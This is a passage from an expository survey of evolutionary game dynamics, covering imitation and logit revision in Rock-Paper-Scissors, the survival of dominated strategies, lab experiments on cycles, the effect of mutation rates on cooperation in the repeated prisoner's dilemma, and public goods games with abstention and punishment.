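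### One peer, two peers or many

In the stag hunt, the number of candidates c changed only how fast imitative logit choosers moved. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for any two strategies, the odds of copying in one direction rather than the other are still exp(payoff difference/η), whatever c is. But there are now three pairs of strategies, and c changes the speed of the flow between some pairs more than between others, so it also changes the direction of the population's path.

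The effect is clearest when nearly everyone plays Rock. Paper, which beats Rock, is growing from a small base, and Scissors is shrinking. If u is exp(payoff advantage over Rock/η), the growth rate of a rare strategy in a large population is

(c − 1)(u − 1)/(u + c − 1)

The advantage is w for Paper and −ℓ for Scissors. The table shows both rates for w = 1 and η = 1.

| Candidates c (own strategy included) | Paper grows at rate | Scissors shrinks at rate, ℓ = 1 | Scissors shrinks at rate, ℓ = 2 |
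|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Very large | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Each strategy alternately grows and shrinks. Over each full cycle, the population moves away from the edge if scarce strategies grow faster than they shrink, and closer to it if they shrink faster.

With ℓ = 1, the standard game, the two rates are equal when a reviser samples one peer, and the orbits are closed. With two or more peers, the population spirals in towards the even mix. With ℓ = 2, the even mix is unstable for every c. Strategies die out if revisers sample one or two peers. If they sample three or more, the population settles into a cycle that lies between the even mix and the edge, and a large population can keep all three strategies for a very long time.

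Larger samples help rare strategies with high payoffs because a revising agent is more likely to see someone using them. The rate at which agents abandon a losing strategy is limited because each agent can leave it at most once per revision.

Hofbauer and Schlag (2000), in *Sophisticated Imitation in Cyclic Games*, found a related difference between sampling one peer and several in Matching Pennies. Two large populations play the game, and one side wins if the two choices match while the other wins if they differ. Between rounds, a fraction h of each population may revise their strategies after observing others on their own side. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a reviser adopts the strategy of the first person he observes with probability equal to that person's payoff. If he doesn't, he may go on to the next person, and he keeps his own strategy if he adopts nobody's.

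With one observation, the rule leads to the replicator equation, which has closed orbits in this game. But the populations here move in discrete steps, and each step follows a straight line while the orbit curves, so play drifts outward until it reaches the boundary.

Observing a second peer multiplies the speed of adjustment by 2 minus the side's average payoff, so the losing side adjusts faster. In Matching Pennies, the winning side always moves away from an even split, to exploit its opponents further, while the losing side moves back towards one. Speeding up the losing side therefore pulls the cycle inward. This pull balances the outward drift at a distance of order √h from equilibrium, so play stays close to equilibrium if few agents revise at a time. Hofbauer and Schlag showed in an earlier version that, under optimal rules of this kind, play stays close to equilibrium if and only if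 the sample is larger than one.

Discrete time steps can cause chaos and cycles as well as drift. *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) proves that both imitative and direct rules can produce chaos when enough agents revise together, even in a two-strategy game like Hawk-Dove. For Rock-Paper-Scissors with logit choice in discrete time, *Bifurcation analysis of the rock–paper–scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics* (Umezuki, 2018) reports closed curves around the equilibrium and, for some parameters, a cycle of period three.

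### How a strictly dominated strategy survives

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy has a higher payoff in every population state. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that for every deterministic dynamic satisfying four mild requirements, there are games in which a strictly dominated strategy survives.

This can happen in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with a fourth strategy, Twin, which does exactly what Scissors does but always earns 0.1 less. Let w = 1 and ℓ = 2, and suppose that 10% of agents play Rock, 60% Paper, 28% Scissors and 2% Twin. Paper is common, so Scissors earns 0.4 and Twin 0.3, while Rock earns −0.9 and Paper −0.5.

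Agents who compare their payoff with that of a strategy from the list rarely compare Scissors with Twin, because few use either. Most play Paper, and a Paper player who considers Twin finds it nearly as attractive as Scissors. Twin gains a net 89 users for every 100 that Scissors gains, though it started with one-fourteenth as many. When Rock becomes common and Scissors and Twin both do badly, agents leave the two at similar rates. Because the cycle never ends, Twin gains new users each time round. At a stable mix it would stop gaining users and gradually lose those it had to better strategies.

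Under imitation with the same comparison, Twin gains only about 6 users for every 100 that Scissors gains, because revisers seldom meet a Twin player. This is slightly below the existing ratio of 7 Twin players to 100 Scissors players. The ratio keeps falling at a steady rate proportional to the payoff gap of 0.1, whatever the rest of the population does, so Twin dies out.

Direct logit choosers keep a dominated strategy for a simpler reason. They choose every strategy with positive probability, and they pick Twin exp(−0.1/η) times as often as Scissors. That is 37% as often at η = 0.1 and 0.7% as often at η = 0.02, so Twin disappears as noise goes to zero. Exact best response is an exception among direct rules because someone who always picks the best strategy never chooses Twin.

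How revising agents find candidate strategies matters more here than whether they copy others. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022), Mertikopoulos and Viossat attribute the difference between direct rules and standard imitation to the fact that only direct rules favour rare strategies. They show that some reasonable imitation rules also favour rare or common strategies, and that dominated strategies can then survive at substantial shares, even if they are much worse. For example, an agent who observes several people and considers each distinct strategy once gives a rare strategy more weight than its share of the population.

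Other departures from standard imitation still eliminate dominated strategies. In *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2024), agents compare themselves mostly with people whose strategies resemble their own. Strictly dominated strategies still die out, though at a different speed. Loginov's agents, who react only to the outcome of one match, also eliminate any strategy that another single strategy dominates.

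### Cycles in the laboratory

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) ran 11 sessions with groups of eight students. In each three-minute period, every participant played against the average of the group. They used one stable payoff matrix, in which a win beat a tie by five times as much as a loss fell short of it, and two unstable ones with the ratio reversed. All three had the same equilibrium, with strategy shares of 25%, 25% and 50% and a payoff of 48. The predicted cycles in the two unstable games ran in opposite directions.

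Participants chose by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed the current payoff of every possible mixture of strategies. This gave them the information that direct choice requires, so they had no need to copy anyone. In some periods they could change their choice continuously, either instantly or at a limited speed. In others they chose simultaneously, once every nine seconds.

With continuous choice and unstable payoffs, the group cycled persistently and in the predicted direction in each game. Average choices were closer to the time average of the Shapley triangle than to the Nash equilibrium. In the unstable game with instant adjustment, for example, participants played Paper 31.8% of the time, compared with 31% for the triangle and 25% for the equilibrium. Average payoffs in that game ranged from 49.1 to 50.7 across the four choice conditions, compared with 47.6 to 48.0 in the stable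 game.

The cycles were smaller than the triangle in every condition, which fits noisy choice. Cason and colleagues calculate that logit choosers would cycle in the unstable games only if their precision, 1/η, exceeded about 0.18, meaning a noise level η below about 5.6 payoff points.

Logit choice fits the stable game less well. It predicts that cycles die out at any noise level, but they continued, and the group was typically about 0.10 away from equilibrium even in later periods. Cason and colleagues point out that cycles may persist even with stable payoffs if people adjust in steps that are too large. Chance could also explain the cycles. If random steps kept small cycles going among 1,000 simulated agents, a group of eight would have even more trouble settling down.

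The experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Gneezy and Nowak, published in 2015, used simultaneous choices throughout. Cason and colleagues describe its design from a 2012 working paper. In each of 30 sessions, eight participants played 100 rounds against everyone else in their group. A loss cost 1 and a win paid 0.1, 1 or 3, depending on the treatment. Average play was close to the even mix in all three treatments. The typical distance from that mix in a given round was about what eight people choosing at random would produce, except when a win paid 0.1, where it was larger. The working paper reported no evidence of cycles.

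Cycles would have been hard to see in such data. If eight people each choose one of three strategies at random, the group's average squared distance from the even mix is 0.083. That average was about 0.01 in later periods of Cason and colleagues' continuous stable game, where participants could choose mixtures. Simultaneous choice of single strategies therefore produces enough scatter to hide a moderate cycle. Cason and colleagues did find consistent rotation under simultaneous choice in their unstable game, by counting how often the group crossed a fixed line in each direction, but the same count showed no clear direction in the stable game.

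Both kinds of revision rule predict the larger distance observed when a win paid 0.1, so it doesn't show which one people used. Direct logit choice makes the even mix unstable in that game if η is below 0.15, and imitation makes it unstable at any noise level.

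## The repeated prisoner's dilemma under rare and frequent mutation

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a cycle, as Rock-Paper-Scissors does, but one step of it happens by chance alone, whereas payoffs drive every step in Rock-Paper-Scissors. This makes long-run behaviour unusually sensitive to how often agents mutate.

The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other player gains 3, and a player who defects does nothing. Two cooperators therefore earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. In a single round, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. But if the same two players meet for ten rounds, each can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other did before.

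This example uses three strategies. ALLC always cooperates, ALLD always defects, and tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The table gives the average payoff per round to the strategy on the left.

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| ALLD | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| TFT | 2 | −0.1 | 2 |

TFT loses only the first round to a defector. It always cooperates with ALLC and with itself, so TFT and ALLC earn the same when there are no defectors. ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. TFT is not strict because ALLC earns as much against TFT as TFT does.

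Under the replicator equation, TFT spreads among defectors only if its share exceeds a threshold, here 0.1/1.8, or 5.6%. Nowak, Sasaki, Taylor and colleagues (2004) call this threshold the invasion barrier in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. An infinite population that starts below the barrier returns to ALLD, but a finite one can cross it by chance.

### From 231 states to three

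Twenty agents choosing among three strategies can be in 231 different states, counting only how many agents use each strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof showed in 2006 that when mutation is rare, a Markov chain with only three states is enough to find the long-run distribution.

If the mutation rate ε is very small, one mutant's strategy takes over or dies out long before the next mutant appears. The population therefore spends a share of order ε of its time in states with two strategies and even less in states with all three, so payoffs in the three-strategy states do not affect the limit as ε → 0. The population moves from "everyone plays i" to "everyone plays j" when a j mutant appears and takes over, so the probability of this move is the mutation rate from i to j multiplied by the fixation probability. The long-run shares are the stationary distribution of the Markov chain with these transition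 probabilities.

The fixation probability has an exact formula. Let d(k) be the mutant strategy's payoff advantage when k agents use it, and h(k) the chance that it then takes over. Under the Fermi rule, a step up is exp(βd(k)) times as likely as a step down. Since h(k) must equal its expected value after the next step, each increment h(k + 1) − h(k) is exp(−βd(k)) times the one before. The increments add up to 1, and the first of them is h(1). So

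fixation probability = 1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(−β(d(1) + … + d(l))))

where l runs from 1 to N − 1. If payoffs are equal, every term is 1 and the answer is 1/N. The formula works for other imitation rules if exp(βd) is replaced by their odds of a step up against a step down.

Take N = 20 and β = 1. For TFT among defectors, d(k) = (1.8k − 4)/19. TFT players earn less than defectors when there are one or two of them, and more when there are at least three. The initial disadvantage is small enough that a single TFT player takes over with probability 0.142, nearly three times the neutral value of 0.05. The table gives all six fixation probabilities.

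| Everyone plays | lone ALLC takes over | lone ALLD takes over | lone TFT takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | – | 0.686 | 0.05 |
| ALLD | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | – | 0.142 |
| TFT | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | – |

Suppose each mutant is equally likely to use either of the other two strategies, so that the transition probabilities per mutant are half of these numbers. With three strategies the stationary shares have a closed form. Writing ρᵢⱼ for the probability that a lone j takes over a population of i, the weight on state i is

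ρⱼᵢρₖᵢ + ρⱼᵢρₖⱼ + ρₖᵢρⱼₖ

where j and k are the other two strategies. The weights are 0.0071 for ALLC, 0.0343 for ALLD and 0.1041 for TFT. Dividing by their sum gives long-run shares of 4.9%, 23.6% and 71.6%.

### The tit-for-tat cycle

On average, about 14 mutants appear in a population of ALLD players before TFT takes over. A TFT population lasts for about 40 mutants and then drifts to ALLC, because copying between the two strategies is equally likely in either direction. ALLC lasts for fewer than three mutants, and ALLD usually replaces it. If a mutant appears once in a million revisions, a full cycle takes about 60 million revisions.

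Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found these oscillations from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. They also found that the time average can be concentrated entirely on TFT, even though ALLD is the only strict equilibrium. The worked example suggests this happens because no rival beats TFT, so the population leaves it only by drift, and the chance that a neutral mutant takes over shrinks as 1/N.

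Errors weaken this protection. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studies players who may defect by mistake. Two TFT players then fall into long runs of retaliation, while an ALLC player forgives and earns more, so selection lets ALLC invade. In the paper's example with 100 agents, a lone TFT player takes over from defectors with probability 0.013, only slightly above the 0.01 expected under neutral drift.

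The shares also depend on the intensity of selection.

| β | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | Chance that a lone TFT replaces ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 16.9% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 0.070 |
| 1 | 4.9% | 23.6% | 71.6% | 0.142 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 32.0% | 64.9% | 0.096 |
| 30 | 0.8% | 82.1% | 17.1% | 0.010 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 0.000001 |

TFT does best at moderate β. When selection is weak, payoffs hardly matter. When it is strong, the small loss of the first TFT player among defectors becomes decisive. At β = 100, he is about 100,000 times as likely to copy a defector he meets as the defector is to copy him. Stronger selection therefore keeps the population at defection for longer, but it doesn't prolong TFT's stay because drift from TFT to ALLC is equally fast at every β. Adding up payoffs over the ten rounds instead of averaging them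 has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

### How many rounds, and how many agents

Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, asked which strategy survives when mutation goes to zero first and the population then grows without limit. They added a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. With any finite number of rounds, ALLD survives. With infinitely many, the first round is a negligible part of the total, so a defector gains nothing from it and ALLD disappears.

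With infinitely many rounds and the payoffs used here, the population spends two-thirds of its time at TFT and one-third at win-stay, lose-shift. It drifts between the two at the same rate in each direction. But from win-stay, lose-shift it is equally likely to drift to ALLC, from which it passes quickly through ALLD to TFT. The population therefore leaves win-stay, lose-shift at twice the rate it leaves TFT, so it spends twice as long at TFT. If the temptation to defect is large enough for ALLD to do at least as well as win-stay, lose-shift in a population playing win-stay, lose-shift, the population spends all its time at TFT.

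The jump from "any finite number" to "infinite" comes from the order of the limits. For finite games, Fudenberg and Imhof also prove that conditional cooperators prevail in populations that are neither too small nor too large, provided there are enough rounds. In the three-strategy example at β = 1, the share of TFT follows the same pattern.

| Agents | TFT's share, 10 rounds | TFT's share, 100 rounds |
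|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 77% |
| 100 | 82% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 96% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 98% |

A larger population drifts away from TFT more slowly, since a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N. But the invasion barrier is a fixed share of the population, so more TFT players must accumulate by chance to cross it. With m rounds, the barrier multiplies TFT's chance of taking over by roughly exp(−βN/(4m²)) in this game. Defection therefore prevails once N is much larger than 4m²/β, which for β = 1 is 400 agents with ten rounds and 40,000 with a hundred. For groups of ordinary size that interact often, the infinite-population limit gives the wrong prediction.

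### Frequent mutation

The rare-mutation method greatly reduced the computation needed to study the evolution of cooperation, and most work on direct reciprocity, meaning cooperation between the same two individuals over repeated meetings, came to rely on it. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, point out that mutation rates estimated from experiments with people are far above the range in which the approximation holds. They therefore simulated the process at many mutation rates.

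The donation game has a benefit of 1, a cost c between 0 and 1, and infinitely many rounds. A strategy specifies the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Mutants draw both probabilities at random. All agents revise at once, using the Fermi rule with β = 10. Rare mutation produced no substantial cooperation when the cost exceeded half the benefit. In populations of 100, mutation rates between 1% and 3% produced high levels of cooperation even as the cost approached the benefit.

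If every choice is a mutation, agents cooperate half the time. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, because a random population contains many agents worth exploiting. At a rate of roughly 10%, cooperation jumps to nearly 100%, and at around 0.01% it falls towards zero again. Tkadlec and colleagues call the first dip the valley and the later peak the hump.

One model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has three strategies: always defect (ALLD), always cooperate (ALLC) and generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the other player cooperates and does so with probability 0.1 after a defection. With 100 agents and a cost of 0.7, nearly everyone defects nearly all the time at mutation rates below 0.4%. Between about 2.5% and 6%, most agents play generous tit-for-tat and the cooperation rate is about 90%.

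In the reduced chain, which describes the limit of rare mutation, the population defects more than 99.9% of the time. Generous tit-for-tat earns more than defection only once 28 of the 100 agents use it, and when agents revise one at a time, a lone mutant's strategy spreads past that threshold about once in 220,000 attempts. One in 100 ALLC mutants takes over a generous tit-for-tat population by drift, and defectors then exploit the ALLC players.

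Mutation changes both steps. Among defectors, new mutants keep arriving, so an invader need not start alone and its strategy reaches the critical number sooner. Among cooperators, mutation keeps a few defectors around. Against each of them, an ALLC player loses 0.7 per round and a generous tit-for-tat player only 0.07, so the two strategies no longer tie. If one defector is always present, the payoff gap is only 0.006, but it reduces a lone ALLC mutant's chance of taking over from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. At these payoffs, keeping an average of one defector in the population takes a mutation rate of about 2%, near the lower end of the range where cooperation peaked.

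Tkadlec and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing ALLC with a second copy of ALLD. Cooperation was then high at all low mutation rates, because the population could no longer drift from generous tit-for-tat to ALLC. They also found that variation in behaviour can support cooperation even when agents do not pass it on.

### Larger populations

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, applied the same idea to populations of up to 100,000. He made this possible by having each agent choose just one partner per generation, which is a round in which everyone may revise their strategy. His agents react to what both players did in the previous round, so a strategy consists of four probabilities. He draws mutants with a bias towards extreme strategies, making each probability almost 0 a third of the time, almost 1 a third of the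 time, and otherwise random.

His most detailed analysis concerns a donation game in which the cost is 95% of the benefit. He classed the population as cooperative once its payoff rose above 90% of the maximum, until it fell below 70%, and as defective once its payoff fell below 10%, until it rose above 30%. With 1,000 agents and β = 100, the results were:

| Mutation rate | Where the population spends its time |
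|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | More time defecting than cooperating, little in between |
| 0.5% to 5% | Cooperating nearly all the time |
| Above 5% | In between nearly all the time |

When the mutation rate is above 5%, mutation produces random strategies faster than selection can remove them. Biologists call this limit an error threshold. When the rate is below 0.01%, the population alternates between long periods of cooperation and longer periods of defection.

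Nowak explains the good results at intermediate mutation rates by measuring how long each spell lasts, with β = 10. The first mechanism is the supply of invaders. Defection ends when mutation produces a cluster of strategies resembling TFT. When mutation was rare, spells of defection lasted about 80,000 generations in populations of 1,000 and 270,000 in populations of 100, compared with only a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.5%.

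The second mechanism affects how long cooperation lasts. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift towards forgiving too much. In a large population, mutation maintains a diverse mix of cooperative strategies, which slows this drift. With 1,000 agents, spells of cooperation lasted about 50,000 generations at a mutation rate of 0.03%, about 2.5 times as long as under very rare mutation. With 500 agents, the spells first shortened as mutation increased and then lengthened again, though not quite to their original length. With 100 agents, more mutation always shortened them.

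Mutation still helps a population of 100, because it shortens defection far more than it shortens cooperation. But only the first mechanism operates, so the peak is lower and narrower. Nowak describes the cooperative state of small populations as shallow, partly because of the cost of 0.95. At that cost, generous tit-for-tat must forgive less than 5% of defections to stop defectors from profiting, compared with less than 30% at a cost of 0.7, so a little drift is enough to undo it. Drift is also faster in small populations. A neutral strategy that takes over needs a number of generations proportional to N, so 100 agents can become too lenient about ten times as quickly as 1,000. Tkadlec and colleagues saw mutation stabilise cooperation with only 100 agents, possibly because their game left more room for forgiveness.

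Strong selection again has drawbacks as well as benefits. With 1,000 agents, the mutation rate needed for majority cooperation rose from 0.01% at β = 100 to 0.08% at β = 1,000 and 0.6% at β = 10,000. At β = 10,000, populations of 100 cooperated at most about 15% of the time. As in the example with 20 agents, intense selection makes defectors hard to dislodge because it acts more reliably against the first few reciprocators.

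In large populations, cooperation survived costs of up to 99.7% of the benefit and collapsed at 99.8%. Larger populations always did at least slightly better. When the cost was 99% of the benefit, cooperation failed completely below about 2,500 agents and reached about 91% with 100,000.

### Which conclusions survive

The reduced chain is exact in the limit of rare mutation, and the simulations don't contradict it there. They do cast doubt on using that limit for populations that mutate occasionally, where two of its best-known lessons about the prisoner's dilemma change. One is that cooperation needs a benefit of at least twice the cost. At mutation rates around 1%, a hundred agents can cooperate well below that ratio, and a thousand can cooperate when the benefit barely exceeds the cost.

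The other concerns population size. Tkadlec and colleagues prove that if ALLC, ALLD and generous tit-for-tat are the only strategies, rare mutation leads a large population to defect virtually all the time. In Nowak's simulations, by contrast, cooperation depends on the population being large. He obtained nearly the same results when games ended after 1,000 rounds on average, so the results do not depend on infinite repetition.

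The approximation that the population settles each contest before the next mutant appears already fails at low mutation rates here, because ALLC and its reciprocating neighbours earn equal payoffs. With 100 agents revising one at a time, a neutral mutant's strategy that takes over needs about 20,000 revisions to do so. At a mutation rate of 0.1%, about 20 other mutants arrive in that time, and any defectors among them break the tie. The approximation would need a mutation rate well below one in 20,000. The rate had to be lower still in Hawk-Dove, where strategies can coexist.

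Not every study finds that mutation helps. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) reports a sweep of mutation rates with 100 agents and β = 2. Cooperation was highest without mutation, at 82.5%, and fell to 75.6% at a mutation rate of 30%. With eight runs per setting, the decline is only slightly larger than its margin of error. More importantly, the 82.5% depends on the starting conditions, as any outcome of pure imitation does, so it does not predict long-run cooperation under very rare mutation. Cooperation was also already common in this setting, which left mutation little room to increase it. Tkadlec and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies that varied the mutation rate and found no benefit.

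### Where mutants come from

All these results depend on which mutants appear, as well as how many. In the reduced chain, the long-run shares depend on the ratios of the mutation rates. If defectors in the example with 20 agents and β = 1 produce TFT mutants only a tenth as often as before, TFT's share falls from 72% to 23% and ALLD's rises from 24% to 75%.

Fudenberg and Imhof's 2006 paper gives an example with three strategies, each a strict equilibrium, and ten agents. When players of the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often, its share rises from 6% to 87%. With 50 agents, the same change raises it only from almost nothing to 0.4%, because fixation probabilities then differ by much more than a factor of a hundred. A larger population does not limit the effect of mutation rates in this way when the outcome depends on neutral drift, because the probability of fixation by drift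 falls only as 1/N.

Mutation rates between strategies are likely to be uneven. TFT differs from ALLD in both its opening move and its response to cooperation, but it differs from ALLC only in its response to defection. If mutation changes one feature at a time, the harmful step from TFT to ALLC takes fewer mutations than the helpful step from ALLD to TFT. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced uniform mutation with plausible alternatives of this general kind and found less cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

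Nowak's bias works in the opposite direction. A uniform draw comes within 0.01 of certain cooperation after mutual cooperation one time in 100, while his procedure does so at least one time in three. Without the bias, his populations fell short of the maximum payoff in many games. Intermediate values of the bias worked well. Allowing only near-certain responses worked for agents who remember two rounds but failed for agents who remember one. His results show that evolution can find cooperation at extreme costs if mutation often produces firm reciprocators, and this depends on the agents as much as on the mutation rate.

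Robot simulations illustrate how much that condition matters. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, populations of simulated robots evolved into defectors, and reciprocity never arose spontaneously. When the experimenters introduced an average of one reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and led to fairly high levels of helping. In a simpler model, where one mutation could switch between any two of defection, reciprocity and unconditional helping, small populations cycled among the strategies and large ones settled into a stable, mostly cooperative mix.

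## Public goods games with exploration, abstention and punishment

Tit-for-tat works because the same two people meet again and each can respond to what the other did. In a group that meets once, a cooperator cannot withhold help from one free rider without withholding it from everyone. The standard model is the public goods game. Five agents, drawn at random from a population of 100, each decide whether to pay 1 into a common pot. The pot triples, and all five share it equally, whether or not they paid. If k of them contribute, a contributor earns 0.6k − 1 and a defector earns 0.6k.

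Each unit a player contributes returns only 0.6 to that player, so contributing loses them 0.4 whatever the others do. Yet in a group of five, each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and nothing if everyone defects.

In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) modelled this game with strict imitators, who follow the Fermi rule with a noise level close to zero and decide at random only when payoffs are equal. Traulsen and colleagues use the term "exploration" for mutation because among people it means trying things out.

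### What exploration adds by itself

With only cooperators and defectors, a lone defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a lone cooperator never takes over a population of defectors, so rare mutation leads to permanent defection. More exploration doesn't change which strategy earns more, but because explorers pick each of the d strategies equally often, it keeps every strategy's average share at or above ε/d.

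The mean dynamic for the share x of cooperators is

dx/dt = −(1 − ε)x(1 − x) + ε(1/2 − x)

A large population settles at 5.2% cooperators when ε is 10% and at 29% when ε is 50%. Random exploration directly produces most of this cooperation, 5% and 25% of the population respectively. The rest are players who began cooperating through exploration and have not yet returned to defection by copying others.

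Traulsen and colleagues justify high exploration rates by noting that about 20% of people cooperate in compulsory experiments without punishment, where defection earns more. Strict copiers would have to make about 35% of their revisions at random to reach that level. This estimate treats all cooperation as exploration, though some of it is surely deliberate.

In this game, cooperators make up at most half of the population on average in the long run, however much agents explore. *The Cooperation Ceiling* proves this for any two-action game in which each defector earns more than each cooperator in every mixed state, including games where players contribute different amounts. The theorem assumes that agents revise by comparing payoffs within the population, as under the Fermi rule, and that mutation favours neither action. The proof starts by setting all payoffs equal, which makes the two actions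 interchangeable and gives each an average share of one half. Restoring the true payoffs makes every step towards cooperation less likely and every step towards defection more likely, so the share of cooperators can only fall.

The theorem applies even when contributing is in everyone's own interest. Suppose the whole population shares one pot and each unit paid in returns 1.25 to the payer. A defector would gain 0.25 by contributing, but he earns 1 more than a contributor because both get the same share of the pot and only the contributor paid in. Imitators therefore copy the defector. With β = 2 and 10% mutation, about 7% of a large population contributes under the Fermi rule.

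The paper's main alternative is introspection, in which the reviser compares his payoff with what he would earn after switching and decides by the same logit formula. Under this rule, 61% contribute in the example. Across a large sweep of parameters, introspection raised cooperation above one half in 90% of the settings where contributors got back more than they put in, and it failed only where payoffs had no influence on choice. Introspection thus corrects a mistake that imitators make about their own interests, but it doesn't solve a true social dilemma, in which contributors don't get back what they put in. Cooperation never passed one half in those settings either.

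### Abstaining and punishing when mutation is rare

Traulsen and colleagues added two options, abstaining and punishing. An abstainer stays out of the game for a fixed income of 1, which is more than each player earns in a group of defectors and less than each earns in a group of contributors. If only one of the five chooses to play, the game is cancelled and that player also gets 1. A punisher contributes, then pays 0.3 for each defector in the group to make that defector lose 1.

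For rare mutation, they used the reduced chain of monomorphic states. This chain is unusually simple under strict copying, because fixation probabilities depend only on which strategy earns more, not on how much more.

Without punishers, a lone defector converts a population of cooperators with certainty, and a lone abstainer does the same to defectors. A lone cooperator among abstainers has nobody to play with and earns 1 like everyone else, so the next change is equally likely to remove the cooperator or add a second one. Two cooperators sometimes land in the same group and earn 2 each, so cooperation spreads. A lone cooperator therefore takes over with probability 1/2. Leaving abstention takes on average twice as many mutants as leaving either of the other two states, so the population spends twice as long there.

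Abstention helps cooperators because it shrinks the groups. In a group of two, a player gets back 1.5 units for each unit contributed, so the dilemma disappears. It comes back when cooperation succeeds and draws more people into the game, which makes the groups larger.

Without the option to abstain, punishment does not sustain cooperation in the long run. A population of punishers resists defectors, since a lone defector earns 2.4 from the pot but loses 4 in fines. But when nobody defects, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same, so cooperators can drift in, and then defectors take over. Punishers cannot reinvade, because a lone punisher among defectors loses 0.4 on its contribution and another 1.2 by punishing its four partners.

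With all four strategies there is a way back. From abstention, a lone punisher has the same one-half chance as a lone cooperator, and a population of punishers is hard to leave. A cooperator replaces punishers only by drift, with probability 1/N. If p is the long-run share of each of the other three states and q that of the punishers, the flows into and out of the punisher state balance when

p/2 + p/N = q/N

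This gives q = p(N + 2)/2, and so punishers have a share of (N + 2)/(N + 8).

| Strategies on offer (100 agents, rare mutation) | Cooperators | Defectors | Abstainers | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| The same, plus punish | 0% | 100% | – | 0% |
| Cooperate, defect, abstain | 25% | 25% | 50% | – |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 94.4% |

Abstainers hold the population only 2% of the time in the last row, but without them punishers would never arrive.

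*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) had found the same pattern under weaker selection. With the same payoffs, the long-run shares are 72% punishers, 14% cooperators, 9% abstainers and 5% defectors. If participation is compulsory, the share of defectors is 100%. When punishers fine abstainers as heavily as defectors, their own share drops from 72% to 40%. A lone punisher then loses payoff by fining a whole population of abstainers, and the probability that its strategy takes over falls from 0.07 to 0.005. Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes hardly any difference, because with rare mutation punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom all present at once, so a cooperator's failure to punish is rarely exposed.

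### Punishment when exploration is common

Explorers always keep every strategy present, which restores cooperation through a different mechanism. In the compulsory game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, each agent has four partners. If a share w of a large population punishes, a defector expects to lose 4w in fines but saves 0.4 by not contributing. Cooperating therefore gives a higher expected payoff than defecting once more than 10% of the population punishes (11 agents out of 100).

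When mutation is rare, punishers have usually died out before a defector appears, but frequent exploration always keeps some in the population. The table gives the stable shares that the mean dynamic implies under strict copying in a large population.

| Exploration rate | Floor under each strategy | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| 35% | 12% | 71% | 13% | 16% |
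| 50% | 17% | 58% | 18% | 24% |

At 10% exploration, the punishers are too few to matter and the defectors win as before. At 50%, exploration alone accounts for nearly all the defectors and most of the punishers, but less than a third of the cooperators. It supplies enough punishers to make cooperation pay more than defection, and copying then spreads cooperation. Punishers earn less than cooperators whenever there is a defector to fine, so explorers have to keep replacing them.

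In simulations by Traulsen and colleagues with 100 agents, cooperators were abundant at exploration rates above about 20%. Near that rate, the population had two stable states, one close to full defection and one close to full cooperation, and chance moved it between them. Adding the option to abstain barely changed the outcome at high rates. Frequent exploration can therefore bring cooperation back with punishers alone, without the abstainers required when mutation is rare.

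An exploration rate of twenty per cent is high compared with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which needed only one or two mutants per hundred revisions. Invaders in that game could spread by themselves once they had passed a threshold. In the public goods game, selection removes punishers as long as defectors are present, and only the supply of explorers sustains them.

### Punishing the cooperators

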